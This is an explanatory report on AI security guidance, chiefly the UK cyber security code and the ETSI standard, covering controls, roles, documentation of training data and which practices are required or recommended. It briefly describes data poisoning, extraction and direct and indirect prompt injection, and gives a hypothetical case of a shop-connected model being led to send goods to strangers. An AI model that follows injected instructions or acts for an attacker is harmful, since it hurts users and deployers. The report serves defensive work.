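# Practical security controls and optional practices in AI security guidance

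## What is a security control, and what is different about securing AI?

AI security guidance consists of codes, standards, catalogues and checklists from governments, standards bodies and industry groups on how to protect AI systems from attack and misuse. Much of it is voluntary. The practical part of this guidance is made up of security controls, which are technical or organisational measures that lower a security risk and that someone can verify are in place.

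The *security control* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has eight definitions, the shortest of which is "a protection measure for a system". Six of the eight share the aim of protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information or of the system that holds it. Examples of controls include a lock on a server-room door, a list of the people who may open a file, and a log of who opened it and when. The log does not prevent access, but it lets an investigator work out afterwards what happened. A yearly training course with an attendance register is also a control, but telling staff to take security seriously is not, because no inspector could establish whether anyone had done it.

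Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information. Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it, and availability means that the people who need it can get it reliably and on time. In an example from *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), an intruder attacks integrity by altering payroll records. The three properties overlap in practice. *Data Integrity* also classes ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files, as an attack on integrity, although the victim first notices that the files are unavailable.

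### From principle to implementation

Statements about security vary widely in how general they are, so it helps to separate them into four layers. The table shows what one item, keeping logs, looks like at each layer.

| Layer | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A broad aim, with no method | Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Provision | A numbered sentence, or a short group of them, on what someone shall, should or may do | System operators shall log system and user actions, to support compliance, investigations and repairs |
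| Control | A measure whose presence someone can check | A logging framework that captures user interactions, access events, data flows and model outputs |
| Implementation | What one organisation sets up | A company's chatbot records timestamps, session identifiers and response times; the company encrypts the log, restricts access to it and keeps it for a year |

The principle and the provision come from *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The control and the chatbot come from a guide that ETSI published alongside an earlier version of that standard.

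Controls towards the bottom of the table are easier to check. People can disagree about whether a company "monitors behaviour", but it is easy to confirm whether it has an encrypted log going back twelve months. The trade-offs also appear in the lower layers. ETSI advises the chatbot's owner against logging full prompts and responses unless they are anonymised or necessary for troubleshooting, since a file of everything customers have typed is itself worth stealing. One control can also be implemented in many ways. In the same guide, a small organisation with an openly available model keeps its logs for six months instead of a year.

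### What an AI system adds

An AI system is software that runs on servers, has user accounts and depends on code libraries, all of which need the usual controls. This is why the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is an addendum to a code for software in general. But an AI system also has parts that ordinary software lacks.

The first of these is training data, the examples from which a model learns. Some of it may be secret, and anyone who can change the data can change what the model learns. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Under the European standard, developers shall give proportionate protection to weights that could be confidential and release cryptographic hashes for the components they pass on. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that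 changes if the file changes, so a recipient can use it to confirm that a component is authentic.

Prompts are the inputs that direct a model. They include the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that shapes every conversation. Editing the system prompt can change how a product behaves without any change to its code, so ETSI recommends that developers keep an audit log of such edits. Tool permissions matter most for AI agents, which plan and take actions through other software as well as producing text. An agent might have permission to read a mailbox, make a payment or delete a file. ETSI's rule is that developers and system operators grant only the permissions the system needs to function, and assess the risks of those permissions. An assistant that only summarises email, for example, does not need permission to send it.

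Many organisations get parts of their AI systems from outside suppliers. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes AI supply chains as depending on computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data, each with different suppliers. A company that rents a model can therefore have excellent controls and still inherit a weakness from a firm it has never dealt with.

The US institute NIST also singles out components such as training data, weights and configuration settings in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project to adapt its general catalogue of controls to AI. The title reflects an order of 29 September 2026 that US executive agencies write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" (AI). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms still in use on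 the agencies' websites. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*, so the two terms cover the same systems. Older documents keep their wording.

### The main attacks

Suppose a company trains a model to flag fraudulent payments. Someone can attack the model in several ways, and only some of them involve breaking into the company's systems.

**Data poisoning** corrupts training data so that the model misbehaves. A fraudster might add records that label a certain pattern of theft as legitimate, and the model would learn to let that pattern through. Data from public sources is especially vulnerable because the developer has little control over who wrote it.

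**Evasion** manipulates a model's input without changing the model itself. Fraudsters, for instance, can connect through proxy servers so that the location of a transaction no longer exposes them. Guidance often uses the wider term "adversarial attack", which in ETSI's glossaries also covers poisoning.

In an **extraction** attack, an attacker can send a model many queries and use the replies to build a close copy of it. The attacker can also infer sensitive facts about the training data from the model's outputs, which is known as model inversion. Since the attacker may look like any other customer, one common control is to limit how fast each customer can send queries.

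**Prompt injection** is an attack on models that take instructions in ordinary language. The attacker puts text in the model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker can type this text in directly or hide it in a web page or email that the model will read for someone else (indirect prompt injection). If the model is an agent with access to files and accounts, the attack can cause harmful actions as well as bad answers.

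NIST maintains a taxonomy of these attacks. According to an OECD summary, the 2025 edition sorts them partly by which property the attacker wants to violate: availability, integrity or privacy. For predictive AI, such as the fraud model, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative AI, which produces text or images, it extends to prompt injection, supply-chain attacks, misuse and the security of agents. The vocabulary is still changing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) is a draft of the next edition, and NIST is taking comments on it until 18 December 2026.

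### Why a learned flaw is hard to patch

A developer can usually fix a flaw in an ordinary program by tracing it to particular lines of code, rewriting them and releasing a patch. A language model that follows injected instructions has no faulty line to rewrite, because its behaviour comes from the combined effect of a very large number of weights, which were learned in training rather than written by hand. The developer can train the model further on examples of the attack, but this changes the same weights that produce the rest of its behaviour, so it can make the model worse at something else. The developer also can't easily tell whether the fix has worked, because a model that resists a thousand versions of an attack may still fail when the attack is worded differently.

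The European standard allows for this by requiring developers to provide security patches "where possible" and to have contingency plans for when it isn't. ETSI also recommends that they treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests, so a major update takes much more work than a routine software fix.

Poisoning is an awkward case because, as ETSI warns, developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". ETSI therefore requires developers who train on public data to document where it came from, and recommends recording at least the source, such as the page's address, and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports that a page was poisoned, the developer can check whether it was used in training. Deleting the page from the dataset at that point does not change the weights of a model that has already been trained.

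The remaining option is to put controls around the model. For systems that cannot be updated, ETSI suggests limiting the rate of requests, logging more closely, isolating the system from the rest of the network, or running it in a sandbox, a closed environment where a faulty program can do little harm. Its examples are mostly old installations, such as a chatbot tied to a customer database too outdated to support a newer version. The same measures also make sense for a learned flaw, since they limit what an attacker can reach regardless of why there is no patch. They don't remove the flaw, and how well they work has to be tested. Both the UK government and ETSI acknowledge that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems even after an organisation has applied its controls. This is usually called residual risk, and the organisation must either accept it or reduce it further.

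### The life cycle and the people responsible

Because some flaws are so hard to remove later, a lot depends on when a control comes in. The UK government concedes that international frameworks have no agreed view of the AI life cycle, and divides it into five phases, which ETSI has kept:

- **Design:** the organisation decides whether to build the system at all, works out who might attack it and how, and plans for human oversight.
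- **Development:** it makes an inventory of its data and models, secures its infrastructure and suppliers, documents what it has built and tests it.
- **Deployment:** it tells users how the system will handle their data and where the system is likely to fail.
- **Maintenance:** it issues updates and watches for changes in behaviour.
- **End of life:** it securely deletes data and settings, or disposes of them safely when it hands a model to someone else.

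Nine of the thirteen principles in the UK code and the European standard belong to the first two phases. The boundaries between phases are loose. Testing, for example, is listed under development, but ETSI describes it as very important for deployment too.

The same documents divide the work among roles. A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A system operator deploys it and, in ETSI's wording, may also be responsible for maintaining it. A data custodian controls who may use the data and keeps it intact, or sets the policies for its use. One organisation can hold several roles at once. In a scenario from ETSI's guide, a law firm connects an openly available language model to its confidential case files. The firm is a system operator because it deploys the model, and a data custodian because it controls the files. If it trains the model further on those files, it is also a developer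 because it has adapted the model. A business that sells other people's models but has no part in developing or deploying them probably falls outside the UK code.

The division matters most when a developer finds a threat that it cannot resolve. Under the code and the standard, the developer shall then inform the system operators so that they can plan for it, and the operators shall inform users. Without such a rule, a company could easily be exposed to a weakness that another company knew about but had not disclosed.

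### Who writes the guidance

Cyber agencies, standards bodies and industry groups write most AI security guidance. The agencies include ANSSI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidelines for secure AI development were endorsed by 19 international partners in November 2023. The standards bodies include ETSI and NIST. Among the industry groups, the Cloud Security Alliance publishes a catalogue of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains how companies that develop and distribute models can carry out these controls, in 18 domains.

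These groups constantly borrow from one another, and sometimes they share authors. When UK organisations asked for more help with the government's code, the responsible ministry commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at Kainos. He also co-led the software security group OWASP's well-known list of the top ten risks for language-model applications. Officials from the ministry and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed each draft. The government planned to submit both the code and the guide to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI published its own guide in May 2025, and the European standard followed in December.

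## How does a general principle become a concrete control?

The European standard has 13 principles and 72 numbered provisions. Most of its ideas go back to a set of unnumbered guidelines that cyber agencies published two years earlier. Between the two publications, the UK government and ETSI worked out who should do each thing and collected examples of how to do it.

### From guidelines to standard

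The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led the work on *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, published in November 2023. In the edition from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), one of the co-publishers, much of the advice reads like a description of a well-run organisation. For example, one sentence begins "You document the creation, operation, and life cycle management of any models". The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation, but the individual pieces of advice aren't numbered, and an organisation that can't follow all of them gets little help in deciding which are essential and which are only desirable.

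The guidelines also define only two roles. A "provider" builds and runs the system, and a "user" gives it inputs and receives its outputs. The agencies conceded that this arrangement was becoming uncommon, because providers often build on models, data and services from other companies. A bank that rents a language model and builds a customer-service tool on it is a user of the model and a provider of the tool. The guidelines don't make clear whether the bank is responsible for documenting the model's training data.

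In May 2024, the UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* reported that 47% of organisations using AI had no security practices specific to it, and that many did not know what security to expect from developers. It included a draft code of practice, based on the guidelines, with 12 principles. The draft divided the provider's work among developers, system operators and "data controllers", and broke each principle into numbered provisions. Because the provisions are numbered, a customer can ask a supplier whether it meets a particular one, and the writer of a guide or a test can refer to it without restating it.

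The UK government received 123 responses to its draft code on AI cyber security. Some respondents pointed out that "data controller" already has a meaning in data protection law, so the government changed the term to "data custodian". Respondents disagreed more about the amount of detail. According to *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 45% of the 107 people and organisations who answered that question thought the draft was detailed enough, 32% thought it wasn't, and 23% didn't know. The government described the 45% as a majority, although it was less than half. Even among those who were satisfied, the most common comment was a request for more detail or guidance. The government decided to keep the code fairly general because it did not want to be prescriptive, and to put most of the detail in a separate implementation guide.

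One effect of that decision was to remove a fixed deadline. The draft required organisations to review their staff training on AI security at least every six months, but the final code says only "regularly". Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* defines "regularly" as whatever frequency the risks call for, from continuous checks to annual ones. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which grew out of his, suggests that large organisations running a chatbot review the training at least once a year, while smaller ones can log important developments and discuss them. The looser wording makes the code easier for a small charity to follow, but it also makes it harder to say that anyone has broken it.

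The final UK code appeared on 31 January 2025. It included a thirteenth principle on handling data and models at the end of their life. ETSI published the code as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April. The guide followed in May as a technical report, TR 104 128, and the European standard, EN 304 223, followed in December.

The wording barely changed during this last stage. ETSI renumbered the provisions and added notes on how the roles relate to the EU's AI Act, under which, for example, a developer can be a "provider" and a system operator can be a "deployer". The main change was in the text's status, from one government's voluntary code to a standard that national standards bodies across Europe had to publish or endorse by 30 September 2026. They also had to withdraw any conflicting national standard by that date. Wired-Gov reported that the UK government planned to update its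 own code to match.

### One principle, from advice to record

Principle 8 of the standard is "Document data, models and prompts". Its provision numbers start with 5.2.4 because clause 5 contains all the principles, clause 5.2 contains the ones on development, and Principle 8 is the fourth of those. Provision 5.2.4-2 covers training data from public sources, and 5.2.4-2.1 adds detail.

The corresponding advice in the 2023 guidelines was a single paragraph listing what good documentation includes, such as the sources of training data, the system's limitations, how long to keep data and how the system might fail. A company could have written "public web pages" under sources and honestly believed it had followed the advice.

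The UK government added specific provisions on training data after its consultation. In its response, it described them as part of the supply chain principle, which makes some sense because web pages used for training come from outside the company. The published code puts them under documentation instead, and ETSI kept them there. Provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers to document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. Provision 5.2.4-2.1 requires this documentation to include at least a source and a time of collection.

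A developer could meet the first provision by listing the websites it used and describing its method, without recording when it downloaded each page. Only the second provision, which is a recommendation, covers the download time.

For every provision, the ETSI guide quotes the text, explains the risk behind it, suggests one or more measures and applies them to four example organisations. For public training data, it advises developers to record how they processed the data, whether they used it for the original training or for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and what they did to look for poisoning. They should keep these records searchable. A company that develops and sells access to a large language model should record which scraping tools (programs that download web pages automatically) it used. A company that buys data for its fraud detector should keep the supplier's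 contact details.

What an actual record looks like is up to the organisation. Take a hypothetical firm that fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about gardening, partly on pages from public websites. Its record for one page might contain:

- **Source:** thread 5127 on a gardening forum, with the full address
- **Collected:** 14 April 2026, 09:32 UTC
- **Tool:** the firm's own scraper, version 1.4
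- **Processing:** menus and usernames removed, 640 words kept
- **Hash:** a fingerprint of the saved text
- **Used in:** fine-tuning of model version 2
- **Checks:** no duplicates or anomalies found

The source and time come from provision 5.2.4-2.1, the use comes from 5.2.4-2, and the tool, processing and checks come from the guide. ETSI doesn't ask for a hash for single pages, but the hash ties the record to the exact text the model was trained on.

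The firm's scraper can write this record automatically whenever it downloads a page, so keeping the record takes little effort if the firm sets this up at the start. Reconstructing the record a year later would be very difficult, because pages change and disappear.

### What the record is worth

Suppose the gardening firm scraped 40,000 pages from several hundred sites over ten weeks. The forum supplied 1,200 of them, collected over many visits. In June, the forum's owners announce that an intruder had been altering posts from 13 to 19 April, and that they restored the originals at the end of that week. The scraper had collected 90 of the 1,200 pages during those seven days.

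How much data the firm has to discard depends on what it wrote down:

| What the firm recorded for each page | Pages to discard | Share of the data | Pages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and time of collection | 90 | 0.2% | 39,910 |
| Address only | 1,200 | 3% | 38,800 |
| Neither | 40,000 | 100% | 0 |

If the firm has recorded only the pages' addresses, it can find the forum's pages but can't tell which ones it downloaded in the bad week, so it has to discard them all, including 1,110 that were fine. That may be tolerable for a gardening forum, but it would be much worse if the poisoned site were a large encyclopedia that supplied half of the data. Without the time of collection, which ETSI only recommends recording, the firm would then lose 20,000 pages instead of a few hundred.

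The last row assumes that the firm wants to be certain. If it tried to rescue some of its data by downloading the forum again and looking for matching text in its training set, it would mostly find the harmless pages. The owners have repaired the altered posts, so the poisoned versions would no longer match. If the firm can't find an archived copy of the forum from that week, it has to either start again or keep using data that it knows to be partly poisoned.

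Discarding the 90 pages does not change the trained model, but the firm still needs the record to know what to test for. It can read those pages to see what the intruder was trying to teach the model. If the altered posts all recommend mixing two chemicals that produce a toxic gas, the firm can ask the model about those chemicals in a few hundred different ways and see whether it gives the same advice.

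The "used in" line shows that only version 2 of the model was trained on these pages, so the firm can put version 1 back into service while it retrains on the remaining 39,910. ETSI recommends that system operators always be able to restore a "known good state", and the firm can only do that if it knows which state was good. If the scraper had not visited the forum that week, the record would show that too, and the firm could leave its model alone.

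This response depends on the forum's announcement. The record can't detect poisoning, so if the forum's owners had never noticed the intruder, the firm would have had a poisoned model despite its 40,000 well-kept records. The firm would also need to trust the owners' dates. If they were unsure when the intrusion began, the firm could discard the pages from a few extra days as a precaution, which also requires recorded times.

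### How the advice changes with the organisation

The gardening firm trains a model on data that it collected itself. Many organisations don't, and the guide's advice varies accordingly. In one of ETSI's four examples, an organisation such as a shop, a hospital or a local council builds a chatbot on a language model that it accesses through another company's service. In another, a small organisation develops its own language model, for example for legal work, and releases it openly.

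| Subject | Chatbot on another company's model | Small organisation with its own open model |
|---|---|---|
| Source and time of public data | Log the address and time for all data that the chatbot looks up | Require contributors to give the address and time when they submit data |
| Hashes of model components | Not applicable | Publish a hash for each version on model-sharing sites, its own website and its code repository |
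| Changes to system prompts | Log every change and alert administrators when someone alters a prompt that contains safety limits | Keep an open log of who changed what and when, which outsiders can read but not edit |
| Secure supply chain | Use published guidance to assess the model provider's security | Formal frameworks not applicable; consult the published guidance |

The first row applies even though the chatbot's owner hasn't trained anything, because many chatbots look up documents and add them to the prompt before answering, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. A council's chatbot might fetch pages about planning rules, and if somebody has tampered with one of those pages, the chatbot will pass on the false information. The same record of addresses and times lets the council find the page. The repair is much easier than it was for the gardening firm because the model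 never learned from the page. Once the council deletes the page from the collection, the chatbot stops using it.

"Not applicable" means two different things in this table. The chatbot's owner doesn't need to publish hashes because it doesn't give a model to anyone. The small organisation does have suppliers. ETSI excuses it from adopting a formal supply-chain security framework because of its size, but the underlying provision, that developers and system operators shall follow secure supply-chain processes, has no exemption for small organisations.

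The best way to reconcile the two is probably to read "not applicable" as describing the suggested measure rather than the provision. Sotiropoulos and ETSI both stress that their examples are not exhaustive and that organisations can meet the provisions in other ways. Similarly, ETSI lets the small team skip the formal risk assessment framework but says it should describe on its wiki how it assesses risks. Still, a busy reader could easily take "not applicable" as permission to do nothing, and "do this less formally" would have been clearer.

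Neither guide explains how to verify that an organisation has met a provision. ETSI leaves that to a separate specification, TS 104 216.

### Do checklists replace thinking?

One objection to this approach is that people may work through a long list of provisions and then stop. The gardening firm could have perfect records for all 40,000 pages and still overlook a bigger problem. For example, if it has connected its model to an online shop, a customer might get the model to send pesticide to a stranger's address and charge it to somebody else. The provisions were written without knowledge of this firm or its shop, so they could list only known kinds of attack and the kinds of measure that make sense for most organisations.

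The standard uses threat modelling to turn a general principle into a concrete control. This means working out who might attack a particular system, how they could do it and what damage would follow, and then deciding what to do about it. The 2023 guidelines already included threat modelling, and recommended that organisations consider the effects on users and wider society as well as on the system.

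Developers and system operators shall analyse the threats to their systems and manage the risks under principle 3 of the European standard. ETSI recommends that they cover attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a person's data was in the training set. They shall repeat the analysis whenever they add or change a setting, at any stage of the life cycle. The standard's glossary limits threat modelling to design and development, which is narrower than this provision and looks like an oversight. System operators shall then apply controls to the risks they have found, taking into account cost and how much risk they are willing to accept.

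That last provision matters for the objection because it makes the choice of some controls depend on the analysis. Two firms facing different threats could both follow the standard faithfully and end up with different controls.

In the guide, ETSI describes a process in which the organisation maps how data moves through the system, writes down each threat with its likelihood and severity, and lists possible countermeasures. If a chatbot handles only text but runs on a model that also accepts images, ETSI advises its developers to consider what an attacker could do by sending it images. If the chatbot can use other services, such as a booking system, they should examine what would happen if it used them in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose. ETSI also suggests listing all the system's connections and permissions and asking a security specialist how they could use these to cause harm.

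A specialist reading the gardening firm's list would probably notice the pesticide problem within minutes. The results can also guide the firm's testing. In one of ETSI's examples, the threat model for a chatbot shows that attackers could hide instructions in the PDF files that users upload, so the testers concentrate on that attack.

Threat modelling can also turn into a checklist. ETSI recommends standard templates and catalogues of attacks, such as MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange, and it points small organisations to reusable templates in free diagram tools. These help teams that are new to AI, which would otherwise miss attacks that specialists have known about for years. But templates also make it easy to complete a threat model for one chatbot and copy it for the next.

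ETSI's main safeguard is review by other people. It suggests that organisations require a completed threat model before approving a system at critical stages, with input from privacy, legal and ethics staff as well as engineers. For chatbots, it recommends a formal review before each major deployment. This probably helps, but small organisations are the least able to do it, and ETSI marks it as not applicable to them.

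Outsiders are also limited in what they can verify. An inspector can easily confirm that a threat model exists, has a recent date and mentions data poisoning. To judge whether it is any good, the inspector would have to understand the system well enough to notice what is missing, which is nearly as much work as writing the threat model.

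## Which practices are required, which recommended and which optional?

In the UK code and the European standard, an inspector who finds a practice missing can tell from the verb whether the organisation was supposed to have it. The UK government defines "shall" as marking a requirement for the code, "should" a recommendation, and "may" something possible, such as an action an organisation is able to take.

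### Requirements in a voluntary document

The UK code is voluntary, but an organisation that claims to follow it must do everything marked "shall". A footnote in the UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) confirms this, and Howell, in *The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a commentary from the law firm Burges Salmon, reads the code in the same way. The telecoms standards partnership 3GPP has a more formal version of the rule, under which normative provisions are those that people must meet "in order to be able to claim compliance".

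The code can't make such requirements legally binding by itself, but a contract or a regulator can. It also has no official certificate, so a customer who hears that a supplier follows the code has to take the supplier's word for it or check. The UK government considered a certification scheme in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, but wanted industry to lead it after countries had agreed on what to require.

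The force of "should" is less clear. The UK code defines it only as a recommendation. ETSI's *Writing World Class Standards*, a manual for people who draft standards, uses it for something that implementers are expected to do unless they have a strong reason not to. Sotiropoulos is stricter, and expects organisations to follow the code's recommendations unless they don't apply to the type of model. If a small firm didn't hire independent security testers because it couldn't afford them, that would be acceptable under the first interpretation, debatable under the second and a failure under the third.

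ETSI's definition is probably the best to use for the European standard, because the standard refers readers to ETSI's drafting rules for the meaning of its verbs. Neither the code nor the standard calls for organisations to record why they skipped a recommendation, so an outsider often can't tell whether a firm considered a recommendation and decided against it or never considered it.

The guidance contains almost no permissions. The UK code has one, under which developers "may" let system operators and users see the log of changes to system prompts. ETSI changed this to "can" in the European standard, although its manual tells drafters not to use "can" in place of "may". Most of the optional material is in the implementation guides. The guide that accompanies the European standard is a technical report, and ETSI doesn't allow "shall" in those, so the guide can suggest ways to meet a requirement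 but can't add new ones. Singapore's cyber agency makes every control in its companion guide optional.

### What the European standard requires

Of the standard's 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only a "should". Four of the 49 also contain a "should", usually because a requirement comes with a recommendation on how to carry it out. We made these counts ourselves from the published text. In the table, a dagger (†) marks a recommendation that shares a provision with a requirement.

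| Principle | "Shall" | Only "should" | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness | 4 | 1 | AI content in security training; training to suit each role; staff awareness of current threats; secure-coding training for developers | Sending updates through several channels |
| 2. Secure design | 8 | 1 | Assessing needs and risks before building; involving data custodians; withstanding attacks and failures; an audit trail; risk assessment of outside components; uses that suit the sensitivity of the data; minimal permissions; due diligence on outside providers | Encouraging staff to report risks; making sure that providers follow the standard† |
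| 3. Threats and risks | 5 | 2 | Analysing threats and managing risks; doing so again when settings change; managing the risks of unneeded functions; applying controls to identified risks; passing on unresolved threats | Assurance from outsiders who are responsible for a risk; continuous review of infrastructure; regular threat-model reviews that cover AI attacks†; detailed warnings† |
| 4. Human responsibility | 1 | 4 | Technical measures to support human oversight, where oversight is a risk control | Enabling human oversight; outputs that people can assess; verifying the data custodian's controls; telling users about prohibited uses |
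| 5. Assets | 6 | 1 | An inventory; tracking and version control; disaster recovery plans that cover AI attacks; protecting sensitive data; checking and cleaning data; protecting confidential training data and weights | Being able to restore a known good state |
| 6. Infrastructure | 5 | 1 | Evaluating access controls; controls on customers' access to models; separate development environments; a vulnerability disclosure policy; incident and recovery plans | Cloud contracts that support compliance |
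| 7. Supply chain | 6 | 0 | Secure supply-chain processes; justifying poorly documented components; assessing and mitigating their risks; sharing the justification with users; re-running evaluations of models; announcing model updates | None |
| 8. Documentation | 3 | 3 | An audit trail of design and maintenance plans; hashes; the origin and use of public training data | Details such as limitations and failure modes; the source and time of collection; a log of prompt changes; sharing documentation† |
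| 9. Testing | 2 | 4 | Security testing before release; testing by operators before deployment | Independent testers; sharing results with operators; checking whether outputs reveal the model's secrets; checking whether they give users unintended influence |
| 10. Users | 4 | 1 | Explaining how the system uses data; instructions; limitations and failure modes; news of security updates | Support during and after an incident |
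| 11. Updates | 2 | 2 | Patches where possible; contingency plans | New tests after a major update; helping operators to handle model changes |
| 12. Monitoring | 1 | 3 | Logging system and user actions | Analysing the logs; monitoring internal states; monitoring performance over time |
| 13. End of life | 2 | 0 | Secure disposal when handing over data or a model; secure deletion when retiring one | None |
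| **Total** | **49** | **23** | | |

Most of the requirements are for documents that an organisation can prepare and file, such as inventories, plans, policies and notices. Ongoing work that needs skilled people is more often recommended. Three of the eight provisions on maintenance contain a "shall", compared with 46 of the 64 provisions on the other phases.

Logging shows the difference between required and recommended practices most clearly. System operators "shall" log what their systems and users do, but they only "should" analyse the logs. Suppose the gardening firm's model is selling pesticide to strangers and charging other customers for it. The firm could log 300 such orders and meet the requirement even if nobody read the log until a customer complained. It could then use the log to find everyone affected, but if someone had been reading the log, the firm could have stopped the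 orders weeks earlier.

Similarly, operators "shall" have a recovery plan and test it, but they only "should" ensure that they can restore a known good state. A plan would probably fail a serious test if the organisation had nothing to restore, so this recommendation may be close to a requirement in practice.

Human oversight is mostly recommended. The only requirement, marked by "shall", is that an organisation already using oversight to control a risk must support the people involved with technical measures. For example, a bank that relies on staff to approve large payments proposed by an AI agent would have to prevent the agent from sending the money before they approve it. If the bank had never planned for human approval, it wouldn't have this duty, but it would still have to manage the risk in another way.

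The supply-chain principle contains only requirements, but several provisions on suppliers fall under other principles and are recommendations. For instance, the standard requires organisations to carry out due diligence on an outside provider but only recommends ensuring that the provider follows the standard. It also only recommends getting assurance that outsiders can deal with the risks they are responsible for.

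This can leave one company dependent on information that another is not required to share. For example, a hospital that deploys a chatbot is required to test it first, "with support from Developers", but it is only recommended that the developer share its own test results and make its documentation available. If the developer refuses, the hospital has to test the chatbot with much less information, and the developer can still say it meets every requirement on documentation. The hospital's best protection is to ask for the test results before it signs the contract.

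### Why a strong verb can be a weak duty

Provision 5.1.2-2, among the most ambitious in the standard, requires developers and system operators to build systems that can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. The much more modest Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends that records of training data include at least the source and the date or time of collection.

The modest provision is far easier to check. An inspector could check a random sample of 200 of the gardening firm's 40,000 records in an afternoon. If all 200 contain both items, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the firm's records are incomplete.

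Suppose she tests whether the firm's model can withstand attacks by trying 10,000 malicious prompts, and 40 of them work. The model has resisted 99.6% of the attacks, but someone with the same prompts could still get through 40 times. The provision doesn't specify which attacks count or how many may succeed. Probably no language model can comply if the provision requires resisting all attacks, but almost any serious company can say it has complied if the provision requires a reasonable effort from the designers.

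ETSI's drafting manual requires every requirement to be unambiguous, precise and testable, with "clear and obvious means" of demonstrating compliance. By that measure, the recommendation is better written than the requirement. The manual does also allow drafters to start with a high-level requirement and add details further down, which the standard partly does for 5.1.2-2 by requiring threat analysis and security testing. But the details that would most clarify "withstand", such as covering AI-specific attacks in the threat model and using independent testers, are only recommendations. ETSI's separate specification for assessing conformity could settle how much resistance is enough, but according to Wired-Gov it was still in development in January 2026.

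Other requirements include qualifiers, such as "where possible" for patches and "proportionate" for protecting confidential data and weights. Operators can also weigh cost and their own tolerance for risk when they apply controls. These qualifications are often sensible, since a school's homework assistant doesn't need the same protection as a bank's fraud detector, and some flaws have no patch to release. But they let the organisation decide how much it has to do, so two honest inspectors could disagree about whether it has done enough.

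A provision's main verb also affects what it requires. Provision 5.2.2-1 requires developers and operators to "evaluate" their access control frameworks and "identify appropriate measures" to secure their models and data. If the provision is read literally, a firm could comply by listing measures without implementing them. The firm would probably still break provision 5.2.1-2, which requires processes and tools to secure its assets, so the loophole may not matter much. The draft code was clearer because it required organisations to "adopt" appropriate access controls.

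### What the consultation changed

The UK government chose most of the verbs that mark practices as required, recommended or optional after a consultation that ran from 15 May to 9 August 2024. Organisations sent 68% of the 123 responses, many of them from trade bodies with numerous members. Of the individuals who responded, 44% worked in cyber security or IT and 20% were academics. Of the 72 organisations that said where they were headquartered, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America, 11% in Asia and 7% elsewhere in Europe.

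Of the 116 respondents who answered the question, 80% supported the government's plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and 11% opposed it. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make security requirements compulsory immediately.

Support for including each of the 12 draft principles ranged from 83% for supply-chain security to 90% for staff awareness, with between 101 and 108 people and organisations answering each question. This support is strong, but it is little evidence that respondents agreed on which practices should be required, recommended or optional. They were asked whether each principle belonged in the code, and had to use a text box to object to a particular "shall". They had also chosen to take part, so they probably cared more about AI security than the average company that would have to follow the code.

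One might expect a consultation dominated by organisations to weaken the requirements. By the same method of counting, 43 of the draft's 73 provisions contained a "shall", or 59%. In the final code the share was 49 of 72, or 68%, and ETSI kept those verbs in the European standard. The changes went in both directions:

| Practice | Draft code | Final code | Explanation from the UK government |
|---|---|---|---|
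| Logging | Should | Shall | Confusion about "inputs and outputs"; none for the verb |
| Hashes of model components | Should | Shall | Feedback |
| Instructions for users | Should | Shall | Feedback |
| Applying controls to identified risks | Should | Shall | Feedback |
| Restoring a known good state | Shall | Should | Feedback |
| Verifying the data custodian's controls | Shall | Should | None for the verb; general concern about the burden of principle 4 |
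| Red teaming | Should | Removed | Too prescriptive; no agreed international framework |

"Feedback" is a vague reason, since it could mean a strong technical argument or a complaint from one large company. The explanation for the fourth change also gives the wrong provision number, so a reader could easily think that continuous monitoring, which is still a "should", had become a requirement.

Some requirements became less demanding even though they kept the word "shall". The draft required organisations to hold AI suppliers to the same security requirements as their other software suppliers, but the final code only requires them to follow secure supply-chain processes. The draft also required developers to validate that public training data would not compromise their security, and the final code requires them to document where the data came from. The new duty is more realistic, but a record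 gives much less protection than a successful check. All six provisions in the supply-chain principle are now requirements, up from three of six in the draft, but that increase exaggerates how much stricter the principle became.

The sweeping duty to withstand attacks was not in the draft. The UK government added it because "a few stakeholders" had suggested the wording.

### Cost, open models and untested methods

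Where the government did explain its choices, it usually cited what organisations could realistically do. Respondents had complained that draft principle 4, which covered safeguards around a model's outputs and interactions with users, was too extensive. The government rewrote it around human responsibility and cut the "shall" provisions from three to one. It also made sharing documentation with operators a "should" because of the "potential complexities" for some developers.

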